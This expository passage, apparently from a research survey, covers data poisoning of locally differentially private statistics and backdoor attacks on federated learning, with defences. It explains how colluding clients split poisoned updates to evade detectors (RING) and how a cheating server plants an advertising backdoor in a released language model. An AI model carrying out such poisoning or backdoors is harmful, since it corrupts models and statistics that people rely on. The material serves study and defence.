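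If a share β of all users is fake and the target's true frequency is f, this attack raises the estimate by β(2 − f) + 2β/(e^ε − 1). With 5% fake users and a true frequency of 1%, the estimate rises to 17% at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1 it rises to 106%. A frequency above 100% is impossible and would reveal the attack, so a careful attacker would use fewer accounts. Fake users who follow the protocol and only lie about their item would raise the estimate to 6% at either ε.

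Cao and colleagues also attacked a protocol that lists the most popular items. With 5% fake users, they got ten randomly chosen items into the top 15 on all three datasets. They cite prices of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account. At those prices, an attacker would spend about $1,600 to $26,000 to make 5% of accounts fake on a service with a million genuine users.

Researchers have since extended such attacks to other statistics, including the number of triangles in a social network, in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026). Weakening privacy by raising ε does not reliably defend against them, because the attack on estimates of means and variances in *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) works better when ε is large.

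### Detecting or preventing false reports

A collector can look for reports that honest users would be unlikely to send. When the attacker promoted ten items in the protocol with one bit per item, Cao and colleagues found almost all the fake users this way. In another protocol, which hashes the items first, the attack still raised the ten items' combined frequency by 43 percentage points after the collector removed suspected fakes and rescaled the estimates to sum to one.

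Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, improved the detection of fake users. Their method scored about 0.8 in most tests of the original attack, compared with 0.3 for the earlier method, on a scale where 1 means finding every fake user without accusing an honest one. They also designed a stealthier attack that varies the number of 1s in each fake report, as honest noise would. The original attack gives every fake report the same number. They could usually detect the new attack, but identifying the fake users was harder. A user who lies about their answer but follows the protocol can't be distinguished from an honest one.

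The collector can instead require a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a user computed the report correctly but doesn't reveal the user's answer. But a user who sees the report before sending it can still withhold it. In the survey at ε = 0.1, the 10,000 attackers could claim to have the habit, toss the coin honestly and send only the "yes" reports. About 5,250 reports would arrive, all valid, and the estimate would be 15.6%, compared with 20.5% without the proof. For a yes/no question, the proof therefore removes only about half of the attack's effect.

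*Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) shows that, for three common protocols, proofs that limit attackers to withholding reports reduce the error they cause by a factor of order √k for k categories. With 1,024 categories, that factor is about 32, ignoring constants. A fourth protocol, which was already more resistant, does not gain in this way.

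In their scheme, the user first commits to an answer and some random numbers. The server then sends more random numbers, and the user computes the report from both sets and proves that the computation is correct. Because the commitment comes first, the user cannot keep generating reports until a favourable one appears. The exchange takes under half a second per user on average. An earlier scheme also prevents selective withholding, by hiding the report from the user, but it takes over 20 minutes of computation on each side for a single yes/no answer.

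If the collector cannot change the users' software, Sun and colleagues suggest checking the reports it has already received, for example by looking for unusually strong correlations between them. Attackers can cause more error under these checks than under proofs, but less than with no defence. Another option is to have someone other than the user add the noise. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) uses trusted processors for this, so a malicious user can only lie about his input.

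### Federated learning with noise from the server

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to a selection of clients, such as phones or hospitals, and adds the average of their updates to the model's weights. A malicious client can return any update. For example, it can train on poisoned data and multiply its update by 50 to outweigh the honest ones.

Client-level differential privacy treats everything from one client as one record. The server clips each client's update to length S and adds Gaussian noise to the sum, as DP-SGD does with the gradients of individual records. The guarantee holds even if a client ignores every instruction, because the server clips whatever the client sends. In a round with 20 clients, one client can move the average by at most S/20, with or without the factor of 50. The k in the group-privacy bound is then the number of malicious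 clients.

The first experiments tested whether this also stops attacks that the bound does not cover. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a backdoor remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 50 of 1,000 participants in a single round. Clipping weakened it more than noise did, and the settings that stopped it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) tried a compromise in which the server clips updates and adds just enough noise to limit attacks in tests, which is far less than a reasonable privacy guarantee needs.

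In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) tested clipping and noise against backdoors on several datasets. On CIFAR-10, clipping updates to length 10 cut the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26%. Clipping to length 5 and adding weak noise cut it to 16% with almost no loss of accuracy, though some of the further drop may come from the tighter clipping. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time after clipping. When clients added noise themselves at ε = 1.7, the rates fell only to 43% to 55%.

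### Certificates for federated models

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, derived certificates from client-level privacy, using the same approach as for centrally trained models. They trained 1,000 federated models and averaged the scores that the models gave each class. If the leading class has an average score of F₁ and the runner-up F₂, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of malicious clients is below

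K = (1/2ε) · ln[(F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

One experiment had 200 clients and a model that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. At ε = 0.63, the model was 97% accurate, and the certificates covered up to about four malicious clients, or 2% of the total. The δ of 0.0029 was a major constraint, because the formula would give K = 4.5 even if every model gave the leading class a full score. This δ is also more than half of 1/200, so it protects the clients' privacy only weakly. With the same noise, a smaller δ would require a larger ε.

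Stricter privacy raises K for given scores, but the extra noise also brings the scores closer together. The best ε therefore depends on the task, and was about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds and 0.22 for classifying the sentiment of tweets. When the data varied more between clients, the models were less accurate and the certificates covered fewer attackers.

The figures above treat the average scores as exact. Allowing for chance at 99% confidence lowers the number of certified clients. For the photographs, Xie and colleagues could certify four clients at 80% confidence, with the ε values of all the models adding up to about 10.

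They also certified models with record-level privacy, in which ten clients each ran DP-SGD on their own data. At ε of about 0.4, these certificates covered about 12 poisoned images, while client-level certificates covered about five malicious clients with any number of images each. The record-level guarantee also needs the stronger assumption that malicious clients sample their data and add noise as instructed. Xie and colleagues argue that this is realistic because client devices often run a preset program. The assumption fails if an attacker can modify that program.

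### Malicious clients that add their own noise

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, studied malicious clients that can leave out the required noise. The server in their tests also ran one of six defences that try to detect or suppress malicious updates. Adding the noise weakened the clients' backdoor but also hid their updates from the detectors, so leaving it out restored the backdoor but made the updates easier to detect.

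The RING attack avoids this trade-off by having malicious clients coordinate their noise. In the simplest case, two clients want to send the same poisoned update b. One sends b + r and the other b − r, where r looks like ordinary privacy noise. Each update looks harmless, but their sum is 2b. Across four image and text datasets, RING succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against the six defences, 1.74 times the rate of the simpler attacks. Every countermeasure tested reduced either accuracy or privacy.

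These results are compatible with the certificates of Xie and colleagues, which rely on noise from a trusted server. If the server clipped both updates to length S and added its own noise, the two clients could still cancel r, but their combined update could not exceed length 2S.

### A server that cheats

When the server adds the noise for client-level privacy, clients must trust it with both their updates and the finished model. *When the Aggregator Cheats* examines a server that follows the training protocol but plants an advertising backdoor just before release. The server recovers words from the clients' updates and uses another language model to turn them into realistic questions and answers. It then adds the trigger and the advertisement to some of these and fine-tunes the final model on the resulting dataset.

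In one test on medical questions, the clients clipped their updates and added noise. Before any poisoning, this lowered the average quality of the model's answers from 7.69 to 3.69 out of 10, as scored by another language model. The backdoor still worked on 100% of triggered questions. The noise was too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, so the test does not show how well the attack would work under a strong one.

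Even strong privacy could not prevent this kind of attack, because the server controls the final weights and can poison the model without the clients' data. When the server used questions and answers that a language model had invented from a general description of the subject, the backdoor worked 93% of the time. The quality of answers to ordinary questions fell to 4.67, however, so users would be more likely to notice an attack made without the clients' data.

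Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, did not stop the attack either. It also makes malicious clients harder to control, because the server can't clip individual updates without seeing them. The clients would have to clip their own updates and prove that they did.

Some cryptographic protocols can verify that a server has combined the updates correctly, but *When the Aggregator Cheats* notes that they still require substantial computing resources for models with billions of parameters. Sun and colleagues mention a related system, Confidential-DPproof, which certifies, without revealing the data or the model, that a developer trained the model with differential privacy. Either kind of proof helps against a cheating server only if users can also check that it covers the model they receive.
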